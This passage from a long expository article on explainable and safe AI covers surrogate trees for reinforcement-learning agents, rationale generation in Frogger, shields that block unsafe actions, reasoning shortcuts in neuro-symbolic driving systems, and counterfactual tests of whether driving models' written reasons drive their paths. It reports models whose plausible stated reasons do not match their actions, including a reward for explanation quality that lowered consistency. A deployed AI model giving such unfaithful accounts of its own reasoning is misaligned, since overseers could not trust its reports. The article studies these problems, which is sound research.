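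High fidelity does not guarantee good play, as the corridor example would lead us to expect. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man that matched 82.9% of the network's actions but played poorly. In Road Runner, a tree matched only 54.7% of its network's actions but played better than the network, so it would be a reasonable replacement for the network but a bad explanation of it.

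Fidelity can also be high for uninteresting reasons. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), one network chose the same action throughout its recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man, so a surrogate that ignored the screen and always output that action would have matched it perfectly.

Qian and colleagues found that trees generally imitated Atari networks better than weighted sums did. But their trees test 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the image, and these numbers have no agreed meaning. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to turn the trees into prose, which could give a number a meaning it doesn't have. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that avoids this problem by building the tree from the positions of the game's sprites, the figures and objects that a player sees.

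A surrogate can match a network on recorded states but act differently when it takes control. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree closely matched the forces a network applied in recorded attempts to balance a pole on a cart. The network had pushed smoothly, but the tree, which could choose only from a limited set of force levels, switched rapidly between pushing left and right when it controlled the cart itself.

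*ORCAID* (2026) fits small sets of rules to policies with continuous actions and uses the rules to find weaknesses in the agent's network. It mirrors a rule, so that a response to something on the left becomes a response to the same thing on the right, and makes the agent follow the new rule. If the agent then performs better, its network had a weakness on that side. The rule can be useful without being a perfect description, because the agent's performance tests it.

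*Program Distillation* (2026) uses a language model to write a program for the task, with no network to imitate. The language model tests and revises the program, which then runs by itself as the policy. The code determines every action, but the language model's explanation of why it wrote the code that way would be a separate claim.

### Frogger: explaining a move as a person would

Some explainers don't model the policy at all. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it, and tried this on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. According to *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), the first version learned from partly artificial sentences.

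*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) replaced these with natural speech. Sixty people played Frogger, and the game paused for 10 seconds after each move while they said aloud why they had made it. From more than 2,000 of these examples, a neural network learned to translate the board and the latest move into an explanation, such as that the path ahead was clear and it was safe to move forward.

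The researchers trained one version that received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which is all a simple learning agent needs to play well, and another that received the whole board. In a study with 128 people, explanations from both versions scored better than ones picked at random from the players' speech, but worse than the best human ones. In another study, 48 of 65 people had more confidence in an agent that gave the whole-board explanations, and 15 preferred the other version.

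These ratings measure how convincing the explanations are. The explainer receives no information about how an agent chose its move, so it gives the same reason for any two agents that make the same move on the same board. In both studies, the moves came from human players. Ehsan and colleagues say that their explanations do not necessarily reveal an agent's real decision process, and they recommend adding other methods where people need a more technical account.

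The version that people preferred can be less faithful. If an agent receives only the nearby squares, a truck on the far side of the board cannot have influenced its move. The whole-board explainer can still give that truck as the reason, which makes the agent seem to plan ahead using information it never had.

### Must a surrogate sometimes be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should not use surrogates to justify relying on opaque models in areas such as criminal justice. Rudin reasons that if a surrogate matched the original model on every input, people could use the surrogate and discard the original. A surrogate that people keep alongside the original must therefore differ from it on some inputs, and for those inputs its explanation is wrong.

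This reasoning is sound for a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, and VIPER applies it by running the tree. But an explanation that describes only part of a model's behaviour can be entirely true. One example is the proof that an ACAS Xu network always advises "strong right" within a certain range of inputs.

Rudin then considers a surrogate that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. She argues that one explanation in ten is wrong, and if people can't tell which, they can't trust any of the explanations or the original model. For an agent, however, a program can run the network and the tree on the same input and flag every disagreement. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that an approximation can still be valuable if people know where it departs from the original. A flag doesn't explain the network's decision, though, and the flagged decisions may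 be the unusual ones people most want explained. Rudin's case for distrusting the original model is weaker, because a network may fly a drone safely even if a tree describes it badly, and tests of the network can show this without the tree.

A more serious problem is that a surrogate can match every output and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Comparing the two models' outputs would not reveal such an error. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that critics consider any match between an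 explanation and a model's real reasoning coincidental. High fidelity does not answer this criticism, because it shows only that the outputs match.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that a false simplification is acceptable if it distorts only what makes no difference. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but at low pressure their interactions hardly affect the result. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, however, assumed that emissions from roads spread only 5 kilometres, and so attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

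Sullivan turns this into a test called elimination: if everything the explanation treats as irrelevant is removed, the original model should still make the same decision. The kitchen robot's answer "because it was dirty" fails because it leaves out the colour of the glass. Sullivan concludes that the most popular methods for ranking a model's inputs by importance are also liable to fail, but knew of no experiment that had applied the test directly.

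Rudin proposes using models that people can read from the start. Three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. This approach works best where the data already consist of meaningful facts. Someone had to give the Pong tree the ball's position, and the Ms. Pac-Man trees relied on a neural network to process the screen. An agent that sees through a camera may therefore choose its actions by readable rules but still depend on an opaque network for the facts those rules use.

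*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* also objects that a readable model is itself a simplification, though of the world rather than of another model. But if a small tree controls a robot and is wrong about the world, the path through the tree is still the real reason for the robot's action, even though that action may be wrong. A tree that only imitates the network in control can also be wrong about the reason.

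## Driving under logical rules: filtering a network's output and trusting its symbols

The verifiers that checked ACAS Xu used rules about a few measured quantities, such as the distance to another aircraft. A self-driving car works largely from camera images, and nobody can write "a pedestrian is crossing" as a range of pixel values. Designers can instead write rules about the labels or actions that a network outputs, and add a program that corrects any output that breaks them. The final output always obeys the rules, but its labels may still not match what is on the road.

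### ROAD-R: 243 rules about road scenes

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added written rules to a set of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Every road user and traffic light in the videos has a box around it. Each box has labels from a set of 41 for what is inside it, what that thing is doing and where it is.

The researchers wrote 243 rules about which labels can go together. Of these, 214 forbid a pair of labels, such as "red traffic light" and "green traffic light". *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives another example, that a traffic light cannot turn left. Most of the remaining rules state what a label requires. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the rules allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

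Every rule holds for every box in the videos, so the researchers left out rules that people sometimes break, such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings". They also had to drop the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some of the human labels contained that mistake.

Giunchiglia and colleagues then trained six networks on the labelled videos without the rules. More than 90% of the networks' predictions broke at least one rule, whatever confidence the researchers required before accepting a label. More accurate networks did not reliably break the rules less often.

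Many of these violations were probably omissions. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two rules, which is roughly the average number of violations per prediction. One rule requires each box to contain some kind of road user or traffic light, and the other requires everything except a traffic light to have a location. But all six networks also produced contradictions, sometimes labelling a light both red and green.

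### Putting the rules into training or into the output

One way to use the rules is to penalise violations during training. Rules are either true or false, but training requires a quantity that changes gradually, so the researchers used fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose a rule forbids "red and green" together, and a network scores "red" at 0.7 and "green" at 0.6. In one version of fuzzy logic, "red and green" is then true to degree 0.42 (0.7 × 0.6), and the penalty is proportional to that value.

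The researchers tried three versions of the penalty on each network and scored accuracy in two ways. At least one version improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons. No version significantly reduced the number of rule-breaking predictions, because a penalty discourages violations without preventing them.

The other way is to correct the output with a MaxSAT solver, a program that searches for the lowest-penalty changes that make a prediction satisfy all 243 rules. In the worst case this problem is as hard as the 3SAT puzzles from earlier sections, but with 41 labels the solver needed only about a millisecond per prediction.

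The table uses invented numbers to show how the solver would apply the rule about red and green lights if the network accepted any label scoring above 0.5. The penalty for removing a label is its score multiplied by its average precision, a measure of how reliable the network has been on that label.

| Label | Network's score | Average precision | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red traffic light | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
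| Green traffic light | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

Removing "green" requires a smaller change to the scores than removing "red", so the program lowers the score for "green" to 0.499 and the prediction becomes "red". If the light is actually green, the corrected output obeys the rule but is still wrong. The program removes one of the labels to satisfy the rule and uses the scores to determine which one.

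In tests by Giunchiglia and colleagues, the corrections made all six networks less accurate when the program weighted every change equally, but never reduced accuracy when it weighted changes by reliability. Combining the training penalty with the correction on one network gave the best result, raising its accuracy score from 30.8 to 31.8 out of 100 and eliminating violations. The penalty alone had already raised the score to almost 31.8, so nearly all of the gain came from training, while the correction guaranteed that the output followed the rules.

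### How a shield blocks an action

The ROAD-R networks describe scenes but do not drive. A shield is a rule-based filter that blocks or replaces any action that would break a specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents a method for building shields automatically from specifications in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen.

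Suppose a car is on a road divided into cells, with five free cells between it and a stationary lorry. The car is moving at three cells per step. At each step it can slow down by one, keep its speed or speed up by one, and it then moves forward by its new speed. The specification is that the car must never hit the lorry.

The next step is to work out the safe set, which contains every situation from which the car can still obey the specification. A car that brakes from speed *v* covers (*v* − 1) + (*v* − 2) + … + 1 = *v*(*v* − 1)/2 cells before it stops, so a situation is in the safe set if at least that many cells are free. For less regular problems, a program can start with all the situations that do not yet break the specification, then repeatedly remove those from which no action is sure to stay within the remaining set, until there are none left to remove.

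While the car is driving, the shield checks where each action would lead:

| Action | New speed | Free cells left | Cells needed to stop | In the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 4 | 1 | 6 | No |
| Keep speed | 3 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Slow down | 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |

If the network proposes keeping the car's current speed, the shield slows the car down instead. Keeping the speed would make a crash unavoidable, but the crash would happen after this step, so a filter that looked only one step ahead would have allowed it.

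Most of the computation happens before the car drives, as with Rex's compiled circuits. The shield needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works with any network. In the 2017 experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones. According to the paper, the main drawback is that the designer needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. If the model assumes a dry road but the road is icy, the car may need more than one cell to stop from speed 2, and the guarantee no longer holds.

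### Shields for uncertain facts

The lorry example assumes that the shield knows how far away the lorry is. A real perception system might report only that there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, which is the example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023). A probabilistic logic shield combines such facts with written rules to calculate P(safe | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* is safe in situation *s*. It then adjusts the network's probability π(*a* | *s*) of choosing each action:

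π⁺(*a* | *s*) = P(safe | *s*, *a*) × π(*a* | *s*) / P(safe | *s*)

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all actions, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the probability of an obstacle is 0.8, so driving on is safe with probability 0.2, and braking is always safe. The network drives on with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1. The denominator is 0.2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.28, so the shield raises the probability of braking from 10% to 36% (0.1/0.28). The car still drives on 64% of the time, despite the 80% chance of an obstacle.

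Unlike the shield in the lorry example, this one makes unsafe actions less likely without ruling them out. Its advantage is that the whole calculation is differentiable, so a training algorithm can work out how a small change in the network would affect the result. The network can therefore learn with the shield in place and become more likely to choose braking itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) points out that such a shield can account for effects several steps ahead only if its program represents what happens after each action, which may be cumbersome to specify exactly.

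### Action masks with learned symbols

Both kinds of shield need someone to supply the link between sensor readings and the symbols in the rules. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) trained an agent to learn this link from feedback about which actions broke a rule.

One test was Sudoku with images of handwritten digits. The agent is given written preconditions, such as "put a 1 here only if there is no other 1 in this row or column", but has to learn to recognise a 1. At each step, a neural network and a logical circuit together find the most likely description of the board. The circuit gives zero probability to impossible descriptions, such as two digits in one cell. The agent then applies an action mask, which sets the probability of every action with a false precondition to zero and scales up the rest.

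Han and colleagues measured the share of training episodes with at least one violation. It was 2.5% on a 5 × 5 board, compared with 53.7% for a method that learns softer, probabilistic masks and 100% for a standard learning algorithm without masks. For the task of placing ten queens on a chessboard so that none could attack another, the figures were 1.5%, 98.2% and 100%.

The circuit can take a lot of computation to build, since its size can grow exponentially with the number of symbols and rules. For the 5 × 5 board, it covered 125 yes-or-no facts and 782 constraints. But the agent's designers build it only once, and the time needed to find the most likely description then grows in proportion to the circuit's size.

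These tests used puzzles, where a forbidden move does no harm. The agent broke more rules early in training, before its symbols were reliable. A car could not safely learn to recognise pedestrians this way on a public road. Han and colleagues note that the feedback could also come from labelled data.

Rules can also guide an agent without blocking any actions. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) uses rules such as "pick up a key if it is the same colour as the door" to make promising actions more likely during training. The method tolerates imperfect rules, but it does not guarantee that the agent will obey them.

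### Explaining an action that a shield changed

Suppose a passenger asks why the car in the lorry example slowed down. If the network proposed slowing down and the shield allowed it, the lorry justifies the action, but the network may have reacted to something else, such as a shadow on the road. Switching off the shield would not have changed the action, so "the safety rule made the car slow down" would be an unfaithful explanation.

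If the network proposed keeping the current speed, the same explanation would be faithful, because without the shield the car would have kept going. A complete answer would be "The network proposed keeping the current speed. The shield blocked this because the car could not then have stopped before reaching the lorry, and slowing down was the only safe action." To give this answer, the car must record the network's proposal as well as the final action.

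The rule explains less when several safe actions remain. If the car could also have changed lanes, the rule would explain why it did not keep its speed, but not why it slowed down instead of changing lanes. That choice would depend on how the shield picks replacements, for example by taking the safe action the network ranks highest.

A probabilistic shield changes how likely the car is to brake, so an accurate explanation would give the probability both with and without the shield. In the obstacle example, the car would brake in about 36 of 100 such situations with the shield and 10 without it. If the network also trained with the shield, it may have learned to brake by itself, and this comparison would miss the shield's effect during training.

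### When "red light" means "pedestrian"

These explanations all depend on the symbols meaning what they appear to mean. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) studied systems in which a neural network turns an image into symbols and written rules turn the symbols into an answer or action. Because the rules produce the output, these systems avoid the main weakness of a surrogate model, which only imitates the model in control. But training usually checks only the output, and a system can produce the right output from the wrong symbols, which Marconato and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut.

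Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. We assume it may otherwise go. The table shows three ways the car's network could use the two symbols.

| What is on the road | Correct symbols | Swapped symbols | One symbol for both | Action in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | None | None | Go |
| Red light | "Red light" | "Pedestrian" | "Red light" | Stop |
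| Pedestrian | "Pedestrian" | "Red light" | "Red light" | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | "Red light" | Stop |

All three networks choose the right action every time, so training gives no reason to prefer the first, and more images of the same four situations would not help. But if a car using the second or third network stops for a pedestrian, its explanation for stopping will be that there was a red light.

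The answer is faithful in one sense, since switching off the symbol "red light" would make the car go. But the passenger takes "red light" to refer to a traffic light, and the symbol does not share that meaning. A verifier would not find this fault either. It could prove that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is on, but not that the car stops for actual pedestrians.

The fault becomes dangerous when someone reuses the symbols with new rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the network in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. If the network has swapped the symbols for pedestrians and red lights, it labels a pedestrian on the road as a red light, and the ambulance drives on.

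### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues also show how to count the possible shortcuts. Let *g* be the true facts in a scene, α(*g*) the symbols the network assigns to them, and β the rule that turns symbols into an action. A mapping α fits the training data if β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the data.

In the example, the empty road must map to "none", the only description that leads to "go". Each of the other three scenes can map to any of the three descriptions that lead to "stop". This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts.

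The number depends on the rules, the training data, what training rewards and how the network is built. Applying the formula to the same example shows the effect of changing each one:

| Training | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| The stop rule, with all four scenes | 27 |
| The data never show a pedestrian without a red light | 36 |
| The network must also learn the ambulance rule, using the same symbols | 4 |
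| Each of the four scenes must get a different description | 6 |
| One detector receives only the traffic light and another only the people | 1 |

Learning the ambulance rule helps because it treats pedestrians and red lights differently. "Pedestrian" is correct in all four remaining mappings, which differ only in whether the light is also labeled red when a pedestrian is present. That difference affects neither rule. Requiring different descriptions for pedestrians and red lights prevents the network from using one symbol for both, but the network could still swap the two symbols.

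Separate detectors remove every shortcut here, and they also worked in experiments. Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add two handwritten digits, using every possible pair. Depending on the method, between 83% and 100% of the successful networks learned a shortcut, but none did when the network processed each digit separately. However, the digits come as separate images, while a street scene first has to be divided into objects, and the program that divides it can make mistakes.

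### The BDD-OIA experiments

BDD-OIA is a collection of dashcam images labelled with which of four actions are possible (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right) and with 21 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the road is clear. Marconato and colleagues used the dataset to test DeepProbLog, a system that calculates the probability of each action from uncertain symbols and guarantees that its output obeys the rules. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

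| Training | Actions | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels, with a reward for using the symbols more evenly | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action and symbol labels, with the same reward | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Symbol labels only, with the rules then choosing the actions | 64.8 | 60.3 |

With action labels only, the system chose actions about as well as any other version, but its symbols were poor. For some actions, it gave every scene the same description. Adding symbol labels improved the symbols by 21 points but worsened its choice of actions by 3.

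Shortcuts don't explain all the errors behind the score of 39.4. Some objects are hard to recognise in dashcam images, and even a network trained only to recognise them scored 60.3. Some labels were also wrong. In many images where a left turn was possible, the annotators had marked the facts that would permit it as false. The gap of about 21 points between the two scores better indicates what was lost by training on actions alone.

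The system was also confident in its bad symbols. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports a similar experiment on BDD-OIA, with scores of 72 for actions and 34 for symbols. The calibration error for the symbols, the gap between a system's confidence and how often it is right, was 84%, so a user could not have identified the unreliable symbols from the system's confidence.

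BEARS addresses this by training several networks that choose the right actions but disagree as much as possible about the symbols. If one network labels a pedestrian as a red light and another labels it correctly, their average is 50% for each symbol, so the user knows not to rely on either. This reduced the calibration error on BDD-OIA to 58%, and from 75% to 14% for the symbols that determine whether to go forward or stop. Five to ten networks were enough in the experiments, but training time grows in proportion to their number.

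BEARS can show which symbols people should label first, though it doesn't correct the symbols itself. In a test with simple coloured shapes, the system's symbols became more than 90% accurate after people answered 50 questions chosen this way, compared with about 75% when the questions were chosen at random.

### Why no remedy is complete

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) concludes that labelling the symbols is the only sure way to avoid shortcuts in general. In the worst case, though, people would have to label every combination of symbols, because a flexible network could learn the labelled combinations and still misuse the others. Twenty-one yes-or-no symbols have about 2.1 million combinations.

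Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, compare ten remedies for shortcuts. Researchers had tried four of them, including symbol labels, on BDD-OIA, and none had removed every shortcut. They had not tried the other six there.

One untested remedy is to add rules, such as the ROAD-R rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. If a network correctly recognises a green light behind a pedestrian, it would break this rule by calling the pedestrian a "red light". This could work only if the training data contain such scenes, and some tasks have no suitable rule to add.

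Research in 2026 has focused on finding shortcuts before training and on how the rules and the network fit together. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines when a set of rules leaves only one possible meaning for each symbol. Its version of BDD-OIA includes all 21 symbols but represents the data with eight handwritten scenes. These scenes may omit rare combinations that would rule out some shortcuts, so the method may overestimate the number of shortcuts.

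*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) studies shortcuts that come from symmetries in the rules, such as swapping "red light" and "pedestrian". If a symmetry turns one shortcut into another, an evaluation can treat them as a single fault. For yes-or-no symbols like those in BDD-OIA, the paper determines exactly when symmetries account for all the alternative solutions. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) put all the rules and constraints into one matrix that the network can learn from. They found that how designers connect rules to a network strongly affects how well the system avoids shortcuts.

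Large models trained on images and text could reduce the work people do to label symbols. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* suggests that these models can probably distinguish some elementary properties of objects, such as colour or shape, because they learned to match huge numbers of pictures with captions. But they misidentify some basic visual concepts, so people would still have to check a sample of the labels against the images.

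## Alpamayo, AutoVLA and ORION: testing whether a car's stated reasons drive its actions

The previous section's driving systems used written rules to connect symbols to actions, so a car had to stop whenever its symbol "red light" was on. Many newer driving models are vision-language-action (VLA) models, like the Helix robot controller. These driving models output their reasons as ordinary sentences, and no rule connects a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" to the path that follows. Their networks learn from examples how much a sentence should affect the path, and after training it may have little effect.

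### Three routes from words to a path

NVIDIA's model Alpamayo-R1 (*Alpamayo-R1*, 2025) takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and then plans the next 6.4 seconds as 64 steps, each with an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the car turns). A vision-language model writes the explanation. A second network, the action expert, starts from random controls and refines them into a smooth path in five or ten rounds. Each round uses the vision-language model's internal activations for the images, the motion and the explanation. The action expert can therefore base the path on the explanation or directly on the images, and training determines how much each one counts.

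*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts words and movements into a single stream of tokens, the units a language model outputs. It adds 2,048 tokens that each stand for half a second of movement, and ten of them make a five-second path. The network computes each token from everything before it, so the written reasoning is part of the input to every movement, along with the images, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation instruction such as "turn left".

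*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower connection between reasoning and action. Its language model answers questions about the scene, the recent past and what the car should do, then produces one special planning token. A separate planner turns the numbers that represent this token into six possible paths, one for each navigation command. The written answers can affect the path only by changing those numbers, which also depend on the images.

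Writing out an explanation slows a driving model down. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor: about 20 to process its inputs, 70 to write 40 tokens of explanation and 9 to plan the path. Without the explanation it takes 29. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 99 milliseconds, about one metre of it while the model is writing. AutoVLA took 1.1 seconds on average without reasoning and 10.5 seconds with it. The same car would travel 146 metres in 10.5 seconds, so the explanation would describe a scene far behind it. Zhou and colleagues later trained the model to skip reasoning in simple scenes, which cut its average running time by two thirds.

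NVIDIA chose its training examples so that the explanations would improve the driving. The labels cover 700,000 video segments. Each explanation had to contain a definite decision, such as yielding or changing lanes, and could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before that decision. In difficult scenes, a small version of the model trained on these explanations had an average error of 0.87 metres for the best of its six predicted paths, compared with 0.99 metres for a version trained on paths alone. This improvement does not show that the explanation affects the path, because learning to explain may have improved how the network represents a scene even if the action expert does not use the finished sentence.

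### Rewarding words and path for matching

After training on examples, the model still produced explanations that contradicted its planned paths. In one scene at a stop sign, it explained that the car would stop and then accelerate, but the planned path stopped halfway and never continued. NVIDIA therefore added a reward for consistency. A program converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and extracts the intended behaviour from the explanation. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either differs or the program cannot interpret the explanation.

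The table gives the results for a version with 0.5 billion parameters. Another AI model graded its explanations by comparing them with reference explanations.

| Training | Consistency | Grade for explanations (out of 5) | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.62 | 3.1 | 2.12 m |
| With a reward for good explanations | 0.53 | 4.5 | 2.19 m |
| With rewards for good explanations and consistency | 0.85 | 4.5 | 1.92 m |
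| With a further reward for safety | 0.83 | 4.4 | 1.94 m |

When training rewarded only the quality of the explanations, the explanations improved but matched the car's path less well. Jacovi and Goldberg described this danger for text generators trained to be plausible.

The consistency reward ensures action agreement but not faithfulness, since the words and path may match only because both depend on the same image features. As with the kitchen robot, testing whether the words drive the path requires changing one possible cause while holding the others fixed.

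### Editing the model's own reasons

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether stated reasoning drives actions in AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and fed it back as if the model had written it, keeping the images and all other inputs the same. They then measured the average distance between matching points on the new and original paths.

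Two of the five kinds of edit removed the content, either by deleting the text or by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three changed the decision by having a language model rewrite it (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), contradicting it with a fixed template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene.

A path can also shift merely because the wording is different. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues also gave each model a paraphrase with the same meaning, and subtracted its effect:

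effect of an edit = distance the edit moves the path − distance the paraphrase moves it

If reversing a decision moved the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3, the effect would be 0.6 metres. A negative result means the paraphrase moved the path further than the edit.

For comparison, they also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives average effects in metres. The tests used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, which are both collections of recorded driving.

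| Model and data | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision contradicted | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
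| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its content did. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

Alpamayo-1.5 behaved differently. Deleting its explanation moved the path by half a centimetre, but changing the decision moved it 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. This is probably because the explanation usually repeats what the action expert already gets from the images, so removing it loses no information, while a false explanation conflicts with the images.

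Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to only one of the three changed decisions. It has the same architecture as Alpamayo-1.5, but the tested version had learned only from examples, while Alpamayo-1.5 had also been trained with rewards, through reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the path more sensitive to the words.

### How far should the path have moved?

Blanking the cameras hides the whole road, so it could move the path much further than editing the model's words would, even if the model follows those words perfectly. Changing "nudge half a metre left" to "nudge half a metre right" would shift a fully obedient model's path by one metre at most. Changing "stop" to "keep going" could shift it much further. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and would take the full 6.4 seconds to stop, the two paths would end 32 metres apart and differ by about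 11 metres on average. An effect of 0.64 metres would therefore be a strong response to the first edit and almost none to the second. Comparing each new path with the one that the edited sentence describes would be a clearer test.

A weak response to altered reasoning text can also be good driving. If a truck is blocking the left side of the lane, a car should not steer towards it just because someone has inserted the words "nudge left". A planner that relies more on the images than on the words is safer in this case, but its explanation therefore gives little information about what controls the car.

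The edited texts are also unnatural inputs, since the model would probably not have written them about those images. AutoVLA's training examples contained either full reasoning or a short standard sentence saying that none was needed. Deleting the text leaves a blank that matches neither, so the large effect of the deletion may partly come from the unfamiliar input.

The edits also covered different amounts of text. For the Alpamayo models, Manalu and colleagues changed the whole explanation, which is a single sentence. For AutoVLA they changed only the passage that justifies the action, and for ORION only the justification that follows the recommended action. The unedited text in AutoVLA and ORION could still mention the red light or pedestrian behind the original decision, which may be one reason these two models responded less to the edits.

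### Removing the object that the model names

Manalu and colleagues also tested the explanations by changing the scene. When a model gave an object as its reason, such as a stopped truck, they removed the object from every camera image in which it appeared. They used an editing program that also removes shadows, reflections and glare, and discarded scenes where traces of the object remained. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then produced a new explanation and path.

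None of the new explanations cited the missing object, which is good evidence that the explanations depend on the camera images. Many of the symbols in the BDD-OIA experiments did not reliably do so. But the new path did not always match the new explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it would nudge right because of a truck on the left. With the truck removed, the explanation was that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues describe such cases but do not report how often they occur.

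### Why AutoVLA matches its words without following them

In a simpler comparison that needs no editing, Manalu and colleagues took the scenes where a model's explanation committed it to going left or right and checked which side the planned path ended on. The last column shows the say-do gap, the share of moments when a model's stated decision differs from its planned action.

| Model and data | Path ended on the stated side | Say-do gap |
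|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 11% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 51% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 54% |

Random choice would put about 78 of Alpamayo-1.5's 155 paths on the stated side, so the model matched its own stated direction no better than chance, although it responded most to edited decisions. AutoVLA barely responded to most edited decisions but matched its stated direction about nine times in ten.

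AutoVLA can do this because its explanation and its path have a common cause. If the navigation instruction is "turn left", the network can copy it into the explanation and also use it to choose the movement tokens, so the two match although neither depends on the other. When an experimenter changes the explanation to "turn right", the path still follows the original instruction, which hasn't changed.

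AutoVLA's training makes this more likely. Zhou and colleagues had a larger model write the explanations for the training examples, and gave it the correct manoeuvre as a hint. These explanations therefore nearly always matched the path, so the network did not need to learn which to follow when an explanation conflicted with the instruction or the images. Other examples contained no reasoning, so the network also had to learn to plan without it. Manalu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Song's group, in which driving models planned well without written reasoning, or even images, but did worse without the text supplied as input.

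An experimenter could test this explanation by changing the instruction to "turn right" while keeping "turn left" in the written reasoning. If the path turned right, the instruction would be determining its direction.

The poor results for the Alpamayo models call for some caution, because many of their decisions are nudges, which NVIDIA defines as temporary shifts to pass an obstacle. The car may return to the middle of its lane before the 6.4 seconds end, and on a bend the road largely determines which side the path ends on. Measuring the car's position relative to the lane during the nudge would be fairer. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths on DriveLM ended about 7 metres apart, compared with only a centimetre for Alpamayo-1.5, so many of AutoVLA's were probably turns, which are much easier to detect.

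### Coherence in unusual scenes

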